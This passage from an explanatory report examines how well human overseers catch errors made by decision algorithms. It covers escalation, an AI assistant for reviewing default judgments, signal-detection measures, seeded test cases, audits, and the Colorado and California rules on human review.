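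Escalation also reduces the problem of rare errors. Suppose the bank's software gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and 35 of those errors fall among the 200 applications where its predictions are least certain. An officer who reviews only those 200 will meet an error about once in six files instead of once in twenty, and can spend five times as long on each file. If she catches 60% of the errors she sees, she corrects 21. An officer who reviews all 1,000 would have to catch 42% of the errors to correct as many.

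The weakness is that nobody will look at the other 800 files, which contain an estimated 15 errors. A system can assign high confidence to a wrong decision, for example when it reads a repaid loan as outstanding. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own abilities, and that it is a mistake to assume they will hand over unusual cases. In the EU, those 800 decisions would also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Reviewing a sample of them would at least let the bank check its estimate of 15 errors.

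### An assistant that points to the evidence

The clearest recent example of a design that improved review comes from debt collection. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant without a contested hearing. The court must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, and court attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each request.

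Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as the creditor suing too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required the creditor to correct the paperwork first.

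The team then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant. For each narrow question, such as whether the creditor stated the date of the last payment, a language model searches the files and picks out relevant quotations and tables. The software discards any that it cannot find in the documents. The model then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

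To test it, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same checklist and files. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. For a review of seven requirements, that cuts the time from nearly six minutes to a little over four.

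| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Evidence supports the balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Creditor asks for no more than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

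On the other two requirements, nearly everyone was right with or without help. Students working with the assistant matched or beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences may be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound claims, which helps creditors more than debtors. Where a defect should have prevented judgment, unaided students rejected the claim in 8 of 11 reviews and assisted students in 9. Debtors gained more where the creditor had asked for too much, which assisted students noticed in 17 of 18 reviews and unaided students in 11.

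Even the unaided students were much stricter than the court. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, which suggests that both matter, although the researchers did not test either separately.

#### What makes it different from a verdict

The assistant issues a verdict on each small question. Unlike a credit score, each verdict is something a reviewer can check against a fact in the file, and she can do so faster than she could have found the fact herself. This is the condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues identified. The three requirements with statistically significant gains in accuracy all involved searching several pages for a particular detail. Tracing a debt through several owners takes more reasoning, and the gain there could have been due to chance.

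An earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues cite supports the same explanation. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, which suggests that the six-page summaries the benefits agency bought may not improve review either.

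A quotation can prove that a document contains a date but not that it lacks one, so when the assistant reports a missing date, the reviewer has to search the document herself. An accurate quotation can also mislead if another page contradicts it. No group in the trial received recommendations without quotations, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the quotations. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, and complacency may take longer to develop. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

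The same design would suit the loan officer's case, since a screen could show the software's list of debts beside the bank statements. It would not help the officer check a prediction that an applicant will default in three years, because no document shows whether that will happen.

### The EDPS's recommendations

The EDPS's 2025 guidance covers most of these remedies and adds several that concern overseers' working conditions. It calls for oversight to be designed around empirical evidence, but the evidence is stronger for some of its recommendations than for others.

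| Recommendation | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Appoint reviewers with expertise in the field | Good, although experts also defer |
| Train reviewers on examples of the system's failures | Some |
| Have a second person check critical decisions | Some, if the checks are really separate |
| Explain the system's outputs | Mixed, and best where the explanation makes checking easier |
| Consider asking for a judgement before showing the output | Mixed |
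| Allow enough time for review | Mixed on time pressure, and little on long-term workload |
| Let reviewers override without fear of consequences | Little direct testing, but support from workplaces |
| Provide stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours | None cited |
| Collect feedback from the people affected | None cited |

The EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among the "flawed assumptions", but also recommends explainable systems. The two positions are compatible if the explanations help reviewers check the output, but the guidance does not require this. The EDPS also restates Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control as "agency", meaning the ability to override when appropriate. This version adds the fear of consequences but omits the original point about tiredness and boredom.

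A lack of experiments is not a good reason to reject the last few recommendations. Fair pay is justified without experiments, and an applicant who knows she repaid her loan may, by complaining, expose an error that no reviewer could see. But a bank that adopts only these measures has not shown that its officers catch more mistakes.

### What the remedies cost

Suppose the loan officer needs 12 minutes to decide an application by hand and 4 minutes to review a recommendation. In an eight-hour day, the software raises her output from 40 applications to 120. If she has to reach her own decision first and then spend a minute comparing it with the software's, she can handle about 37, fewer than before the bank bought the system. Halving her quota from 120 to 60 would preserve some of the saving, but the bank would need twice as many officers.

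Other remedies reduce the reviewer's output much less. If she works without the software one day in ten, her average output falls only from 120 to 112. Making an override as easy as an approval has almost no effect on output, unless she then overrides more often and each case takes longer.

The bank has reason to resist the expensive remedies, because it pays for the extra time while much of the benefit goes to applicants it would otherwise have wrongly refused. It may never learn that those applicants would have repaid. Overseers may object too. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people like systems less when the design reduces overreliance, and participants in the food experiment rated the systems with a forcing step as more complex.

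The court assistant avoids this conflict because it saves time as well as improving accuracy, so it is in an employer's own interest to adopt it. But the reviewer keeps that benefit only if her employer lets her keep some of the time saved. If managers respond to a 26% time saving by giving her a third more cases, she will be under as much pressure as before, and the quickest way to keep up will be to stop opening the quotations.

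## How to test whether an overseer is effective

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways to test whether an oversight arrangement meets Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that staff have learned about automation bias. Or researchers can give overseers outputs that include errors and see what they do. The checklist is cheap, but passing it is no evidence that overseers catch errors. The experiment takes expertise and money, and its results may not apply in another office. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running experiments only where the checklist gives no clear answer. This would save money, but arrangements that clearly pass the checklist would never be tested for whether their overseers catch errors.

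An employer also has to decide what it claims its overseers can do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three increasingly demanding things that effective overseers might do: take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A stop-button drill is evidence only that overseers can take over.

### Ability and readiness to object

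An overseer who objects more often will usually catch more errors, even if she has become no better at recognising them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore recommends signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from her general readiness to object (response bias).

In this theory, every recommendation leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, her catch rate and her false override rate both rise. To catch more errors without overriding more correct recommendations, she has to get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

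If suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who objects at random has a d′ of 0.

Suppose two benefits officers, Ana and Ben, each catch 60% of the algorithm's errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct decisions. Ana takes a course on how often algorithms fail, while Ben spends the same time learning how the rules treat irregular income. The last column applies the earlier error formula to 1,000 cases, 50 of which the algorithm gets wrong.

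| | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either officer before training | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 48.5 |
| Ana after training | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 105 |
| Ben after training | 80% | 3% | 2.7 | 38.5 |

Ana and Ben would get the same score on a test made up entirely of wrong recommendations. But Ana has only become more willing to object, and her review now leaves twice as many errors as there would be without her. That could still be worthwhile if missing an error did far more harm than overriding a correct recommendation, but the agency could have gotten the same result by telling her to object more.

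Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested 31 airport security screeners. For half of the images, the screeners worked as usual. For the other half, they were told to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they rejected bags, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. With the new instruction, the other 21 caught 90% of the prohibited items they knew from training, up from 79%, but they also rejected 25% of harmless bags, up from 9%.

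The screeners' d′, a measure of how well they tell the two kinds of bag apart, fell from 2.25 to 2.01. Sterchi and colleagues think this happened because the formula doesn't allow for suspicion varying more among bags with prohibited items than among harmless ones. A measure that does allow for this barely changed. An agency that relies on d′ alone could therefore mistake extra caution for poorer judgement, so it should always report the catch rate and the false override rate too.

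### The system alone, people alone and both together

The most informative test is an experiment before the system goes into use:

1. The agency collects past cases, and experienced officers agree on the right answers without seeing the algorithm's output.
2. It runs the algorithm on every case.
3. It randomly assigns other officers to decide the cases with or without the algorithm's recommendation, using the normal screen and the normal time limit.
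4. It counts the errors made by the algorithm alone, by officers alone and by officers with the algorithm. It also counts them separately for the cases that the algorithm got wrong.

An agency needs to compare the errors officers make when using the algorithm with those of the algorithm alone and those of officers alone. Officers' review can reduce the algorithm's errors even when the agency would decide more accurately without the algorithm. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors using a failing AI did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it.

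Officers in this test know they are in an experiment, so they will probably try harder than usual. A day in a test room also cannot show how they will review files after six months of seeing the algorithm get nearly everything right.

### Seeded cases in live work

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed in an overseer's normal work to see whether she catches it. At the benefits agency, the test could work like this:

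1. Staff prepare files with errors modelled on ones that appeals have exposed, such as a tax record that belongs to someone with the same name. They also prepare correct files that look just as unusual.
2. Software adds these files to the officers' queues at random.
3. The officer handles each one as an ordinary claim, and the software records whether she objects and why.
4. The software stops the decision from taking effect and tells her at once whether she was right.
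5. The agency calculates her catch rate from the files with errors and her false override rate from the correct ones.

Without the correct files, the agency could not distinguish Ana from Ben. The recorded reasons matter because an officer who distrusts the self-employed might reject a file without noticing that it contains the wrong tax record.

#### Airport X-ray screening

Many airports already test their screeners this way. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns straight away whether she caught it, and the airport records her hit rate, the share of projected threats she detects. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image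 Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Hit rates are high, averaging 88% at the airport in their study and between about 80% and 90% in earlier studies. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. Among threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected into bags.

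Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate on planted images probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. It is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who score well on planted images also tend to score well on a separate certification test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests at American checkpoints, which also tested other parts of the security check, so it is not directly comparable with an 88% hit rate. Still, it is a reason not to treat a good score on planted images as proof that a checkpoint works.

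Seeding can also change how people perform, because it makes targets more common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies which found that people miss rare targets partly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. Inserting frequent targets, with feedback, lowers the threshold again. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which short bursts of frequent targets reduced misses but increased false alarms, so sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of laboratory staff who check cervical samples, found that sensitivity also improved.

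Chen and Howe hoped that seeding, which means adding images known to contain a target, could replace the second reader in breast screening. Their volunteers searched for blurred ovals that resembled tumours and appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, two people checked every image. In the other, one person checked each image, and the time saved was spent on seeded images, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Seeding raised both hits and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that it made people better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

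Seeding therefore seems to make people more willing to object, but only sometimes better at judging. If months of correct recommendations have raised an officer's threshold for objecting, that willingness may be much of what she lacks. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of seeding fades within a few dozen cases. An agency that seeds heavily for one week each year will measure a higher catch rate than its officers reach in the other weeks.

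### Auditing a random sample of approvals

An audit looks for the system's real errors among the cases that the officer let through:

1. The agency draws approved cases at random, not just those that led to complaints.
2. An experienced auditor decides each case again from the original records, without seeing the algorithm's recommendation or the officer's decision.
3. If the auditor's answer differs from the approved one, a second auditor settles which is right.
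4. The agency also checks the cases that the officer changed.

Suppose an officer reviews 10,000 recommendations and changes 200, and auditors find that 120 of those changes were right. They then re-examine 500 of her 9,800 approvals and find four wrong. At that rate, she would have missed about 78 errors in all, so she caught 120 out of roughly 198, or 61%. However, four errors are too few for a precise estimate. She could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 20 to 200 errors, which would put her catch rate between 38% and 85%.

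The audit uses real errors rather than invented ones, and the officer can't behave differently for the test because she has already decided the cases. The results come too late for the applicants, although the agency can correct the errors it finds.

### How many errors a test needs

Seeding gives a more precise estimate for less work, but the estimate is still rough. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded errors, her measured catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. She may therefore miss anywhere from about one error in 25 to about one in five.

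An officer takes much longer to encounter 50 real errors. If the algorithm is wrong 2% of the time, the officer has to make about 2,500 decisions, which is more than six weeks' work at 80 files a day. Someone must also work out the right answer in all 2,500 cases, which takes 500 hours if it takes 12 minutes to decide a case properly.

Detecting an improvement takes even more seeded errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing, by the usual statistical standard, that training has raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%, the agency needs about 200 seeded errors before the training and another 200 after it. One officer who receives one seeded error a day would take most of a year to see 200, but twenty officers would together see that many in ten working days. It is therefore much easier to test whether a job is doable than whether one person does it well.

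### Indicators and costs

Two papers from July 2026 propose measures that an organisation could track continuously. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend seeded errors and concrete failure thresholds at which the organisation withdraws the system. It makes sense to choose the thresholds before the test, because an organisation that decides afterwards what counts as a pass can defend almost any result.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, matches each condition for good review with an indicator:

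| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer still has the skill | Catch rate on seeded errors when working without AI |
| She has enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| She forms her own view | Share of decisions in which she recorded a judgement before seeing the system's |
| She stays alert | Catch rate on seeded errors over time, and override rate compared with the system's measured error rate |
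| She can stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

The indicator for skill is especially useful, because a reviewer who fails the seeded cases even without AI needs practice, while one who fails only with AI is probably deferring to it. A reviewer who never overrides a system with a known error rate may be looking carefully but unable to recognise the errors, so Ghanem goes too far in writing that such a person is not reviewing. The paper is a proposal about software security and includes no new experiment to show that the indicators predict fewer errors.

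*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares the time AI saves with the extra errors it lets through. An auditor measures both by checking finished work without knowing which of it involved AI. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. This comparison helps show when AI isn't worth using, provided that the agency counts the applicant's losses as well as its own staff time.

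Lijo also calculates when checking stops being worthwhile. In one example, checking an output takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes ten, and missing one wastes 600. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below that, someone would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors.

In Lijo's own experiment, AI models checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewers' instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The result fits the theory that misplaced trust makes review faster and worse, but it is not evidence about human overseers.

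### Unrealistic errors, disputed answers and surveillance

Like the errors that researchers plant in experiments, seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio for AI models that check AI-written code, which could also help test human overseers. The ratio is the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently seeded errors that she misses. If an officer misses 10% of the seeded errors and an audit shows that she misses 30% of the real ones, the ratio is three, and the agency should not rely on her score on seeded errors.

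Officers may also learn to recognise the test cases, for example because a fictitious applicant has never telephoned the office. They would then look for fakes instead of errors. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly. Altered copies of real files would also help, though the agency would have to protect the privacy of the people in them.

Many decisions have no agreed right answer. Recruiters can disagree about who deserved an interview, and fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that nobody can measure how well overseers detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. An employer can avoid the dispute by planting only factual errors in the test, such as a CV the software misread. But its overseers could then score 95% while missing every questionable judgement, so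 the employer should say that it tested only their ability to catch factual errors.

Finally, testing can become surveillance of individual officers. A manager who sees that one officer caught 45 of 50 seeded errors and another caught 41 may rank them, although a gap that small could easily be due to chance. If officers lose pay or shifts for missing seeded errors, their safest response is to object more often, as Ana did, which harms applicants whose recommendations were right. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the inserted images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive radiologists in a real clinic. A benefits agency could likewise tell its officers that test files exist, show individual results only to the officer concerned, and judge its oversight by the pooled results. If twenty officers together catch 110 of 200 seeded errors, the most likely causes are the screen,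 the workload and the training, all of which are the agency's responsibility.

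## Laws and proposals that require proof of effective oversight

None of the laws described so far expressly requires an organisation to run such a test before relying on human oversight. In 2022 Green proposed requiring governments to publish evidence that oversight works before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The closest legal requirement is in rules Colorado adopted in November 2026, which make companies prove that their reviewers think for themselves, but not that the reviewers improve decisions.

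### Forty-one policies and two flaws

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require human oversight of government algorithms or give guidance on it. They include laws and bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on criminal risk scores and Allegheny County's child welfare tool. He found them by searching recent legislation, academic articles and news stories, so they are not a random sample. They take three approaches, from the least demanding to the most:

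- Restricting solely automated decisions. Twenty of the documents do this, all of them laws or bills. The GDPR's Article 22 is the best known.
- Appealing to discretion. An official may use the algorithm's output but must remain free to depart from it. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence.
- Demanding meaningful input. The official must also give the case real consideration. Washington State lets public agencies use face recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

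Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people "cannot reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions", according to most of the research he reviewed. An agency can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and judges in Kentucky used theirs in ways that widened racial disparities. Requiring reviewers to consider a case properly does not make them able to spot mistakes.

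Green also noticed that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works. When they do cite research, they usually cite it to warn that people rely on algorithms too much. This is odd, because governments often promote the algorithms themselves as "evidence-based".

The second flaw follows from the first. If overseers cannot catch an algorithm's faults, requiring oversight makes the algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. In the Wisconsin case, for example, the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not examine how his score worked because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The court acknowledged doubts about the accuracy and fairness of such scores but allowed their use with written warnings, trusting judges to weigh the scores properly.

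Green's survey shows that many policies allow an algorithm to be used only if a human oversees it. The survey cannot show how many agencies would have rejected the algorithm without that condition, and some might have used it with no human oversight.

### Institutional oversight

Green does not want governments to drop overseers and leave decisions to machines, or to give up algorithms altogether. He wants them to move the main safeguard from the individual officer to the institution, in two stages:

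1. The agency justifies its use of the algorithm in writing. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with an overseer. The agency must also produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions.
2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

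The benefits agency could meet the demand for evidence with the pre-launch experiment described earlier.

Weak evidence for human oversight in general does not show that a particular arrangement will fail. Allegheny's call workers and the clinicians reading knee scans did well, and a blanket presumption that people can't oversee algorithms would have been wrong about them. But the share of errors people catch differs so much between settings that a legislator cannot know in advance how the benefits office will do, and this is the best argument for requiring proof in each case.

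Requiring proof causes difficulty when the evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal, the agency would keep deciding claims by hand, although nobody has tested the officers who do that either. The knee clinicians made far fewer errors with AI than without it, so a hospital that had to wait for proof from its own wards would have kept the higher error rate in the meantime.

A limited trial would reduce this drawback. The agency could run the algorithm on live claims without showing anyone its output, then show the output to a random half of its officers, and seek full approval once it had the trial data. The approval would also need to expire, because officers may become less attentive as they get used to a reliable system.

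The agency is a poor judge of the evidence because it wants the system and writes the report. The public is well placed to decide whether the state should score welfare applicants at all, but less well placed to interpret an uncertain estimate of the share of the system's errors that officers catch. It would make more sense for an independent audit office to check the figures and for elected representatives to decide how many errors are tolerable.

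Public approval also does little to protect unpopular people. Voters may welcome a system that accuses welfare claimants of fraud, even if many of the accusations are false. Green's first stage should stop some of these systems before they reach a vote, if the people applying it are willing to reject them.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, it applies to systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, insurance or public benefits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Organisations using such a system must tell people about it, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask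 for human review.

These duties do not apply to an organisation whose staff decide for themselves, so it matters who has to show that they do. The attorney general settled this in rules adopted on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that the system materially influenced a decision if it produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the organisation looks at that output before or during the decision.

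The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out her own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

An employer can also point to decisions in which it departed from the AI system's output. In an August draft, the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The adopted rules instead treat a departure as evidence in the employer's favor.

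#### The hiring example

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she can produce evidence of her review. If she instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no evidence to rebut it.

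The supermarket's CV tool is a harder case. Suppose the recruiter interviews all twenty people on the shortlist and keeps good notes. She can show that she reached her own view of those twenty. She can't show this for the applicant in 250th place, whose CV she never opened because of its ranking. The tool therefore seems to have materially influenced that rejection, however careful the interviews were. To fall outside the law for every applicant, an employer would have to read all 400 applications.

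Putting the burden of proof on the organisation helps people who, like the Uber drivers, cannot see how a company reviewed their cases. In Colorado, an employer must keep evidence of its review from the start or accept that the law covers its decisions.

#### Independent does not mean better

An employer can satisfy every item on Colorado's list without showing that its reviewers catch errors. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had professional experience and the authority to choose, and they frequently departed from the system's advice. Evidence like this would help an employer rebut the presumption, even though the participants' choices were little better than random.

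Counting departures as evidence also rewards overrides whether or not they were right. An employer that wants better evidence to show the attorney general may encourage managers to reject a few recommendations each month, which would do the same harm as an override quota.

If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law's duties no longer apply and the candidate loses the right to a later human review, just as human involvement removes the protections of Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer confident of its evidence will not send the notice, so the candidate may never learn that she was scored. She can't sue either, since only the attorney general can enforce the law. In practice, the presumption will matter mainly when the attorney general investigates or a company's lawyers fear an investigation.

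Still, the rules improve on the phrase "meaningful involvement" because they refer to time. A manager who approved a ranked list in under a minute will struggle to show that she had and used enough time for her own review.

### Review without AI

A candidate who is rejected in a decision influenced by a covered system gets an explanation within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Staney quotes the rules as stating that AI "may not assist" in the review.

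That ban protects the candidate from a reviewer who sees a low score and then looks for reasons to justify it. Taken literally, it would also stop a reviewer from using an assistant like the one built for the Los Angeles court, which may be useful.

The candidate can't use the review well unless she knows what she is contesting. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required the explanation to describe any human reviewer's role. If a score was a principal reason for the decision, the candidate would learn the score and the data behind it. The Ola drivers had to go to court to get this kind of information.

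Timing limits what she can gain. If the explanation arrives on day 30 and she replies at once, the review may not end until day 75, by which time someone else will be running the supermarket. A person whose benefits stopped has more to gain, because the agency can restore the benefits.

The right also has exceptions, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the rules specify when a company may decline a request. The statute requires review only where it is commercially reasonable. Before the attorney general issued his rules, the law firm Ogletree asked whether this standard could require companies to reconsider hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants. The supermarket has 380 rejected applicants. Reviewing all of them at 12 minutes each would take 76 hours, but if one in twenty asked for a review, it would take less than four.

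### A law that nobody can enforce yet

As of 3 December 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final, according to Staney. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is also challenging the law, and in April 2026 a federal court barred Colorado from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, xAI has 28 days from final adoption of the rules to file that request. If that period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December, but it may not have begun.

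The order covers the 2024 law and any law that replaces it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that violations during the suspension will remain exempt from penalties and investigation. So companies will probably have duties from 1 January that they can ignore for a while without legal risk. Even after that, they will have 60 days to correct a violation.

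### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

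California's rules don't cover a hiring manager who reads work samples and interviews everyone, as long as she understands the AI system's score. Colorado's law covers her by default, unless she produces evidence that she should be exempt. California's definition also doesn't separately require that she have enough time.

| | Green's proposal | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Government agencies | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Larger businesses, and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data |
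| What the organisation needs to show | Oversight works, and the algorithm improves decisions | The reviewer made an independent judgement | The reviewer understood the output, considered other information and could change the decision |
| What follows if it cannot | It may not use the algorithm | Notices, correction of data and human review | Notices, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

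An exemption in California's rules comes closer to requiring proof of results. A business does not have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that only assesses people's ability to do a job or a course, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A person's rights therefore depend on how well the software performs, not on how well the overseer does. An employer could use the exemption to remove the human appeal that might have exposed the tool's mistakes.

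### Too much law or too little

Business groups opposed Colorado's rules throughout the drafting. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft went beyond the statute and that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the draft rules would cost. The Chamber wanted a narrower presumption and at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber pointed out that this offer does not bind him later. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) objected to the statute's low threshold, which it compared unfavourably with California's.

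The complaint about cost is partly fair, because nobody can weigh the rules properly without an estimate. But the rules are expensive mainly for employers whose reviewers would need more time to do what the employer already claims they do. An employer whose managers already read work samples and hold interviews needs only to keep notes.

The complaint about overreach is weaker. People are poor judges of whether advice has swayed them, and an outsider has even less evidence. Although seeing a score does not prove that it affected the decision, putting the burden of proof on the employer is reasonable when only the employer can collect the evidence. One drawback is that an employer could avoid the presumption by hiding the score until the decision is final, because the presumption applies only if someone looks at the output before or during the decision. Hiding the score would stop people from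 deferring to the tool, but the employer would also lose any help the tool could give.

On the other side, the privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asked for organisations to give reasons specific to each decision and to record what human reviewers actually considered. Such records would make sham reviews easier to expose, but would not reveal how many errors an honest reviewer misses.

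### Planning for overseers who fail

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies limit terms of office, require officials to give reasons and let courts review decisions so that they don't have to rely on officials being wise. Laux draws on democratic theory to propose six principles for applying similar checks to overseers, including justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions and transparency.

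The benefits agency could apply Laux's principles immediately, without running an experiment first, by rotating officers, requiring reasons for approvals as well as overrides, and opening both to inspection. But safeguards against fallible overseers can also fail. The hospital nurses, for example, shared their calculations before a double check that was meant to be independent. Laux's principles are a good guide to what an agency should try, but it would still have to find out whether they worked.

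Lawmakers could also borrow from financial regulation and hold someone accountable for the whole system instead of relying on a person to check each output. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise a senior manager if her firm breaks the rules in the area she runs and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. At the bank in the earlier example, regulators would then look at the executive who approved a quota of 120 applications a day, as well as the loan officer who missed a repaid debt.

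This addresses the moral crumple zone well, but only after someone has discovered the harm. It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Parliament first passed a version in which managers had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, then replaced it in 2016 with one that leaves the burden on the regulator. Colorado has taken a smaller step against blame-shifting. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the state divides liability for discrimination between developers and users by fault, and voids contract terms that would shift it.

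### If the overseers fail the test

A requirement to prove that oversight works has little force unless failing to prove it has consequences. If the benefits agency runs its experiment and finds that officers catch few errors and introduce others, its next step should depend on how well the algorithm performs by itself.

If the algorithm alone makes more errors than the agency can defend, or its errors do too much damage, ineffective officers cannot make it acceptable. The agency should stop using it or restrict it, for example by letting it recommend payments but not refusals. Green takes a similar position.

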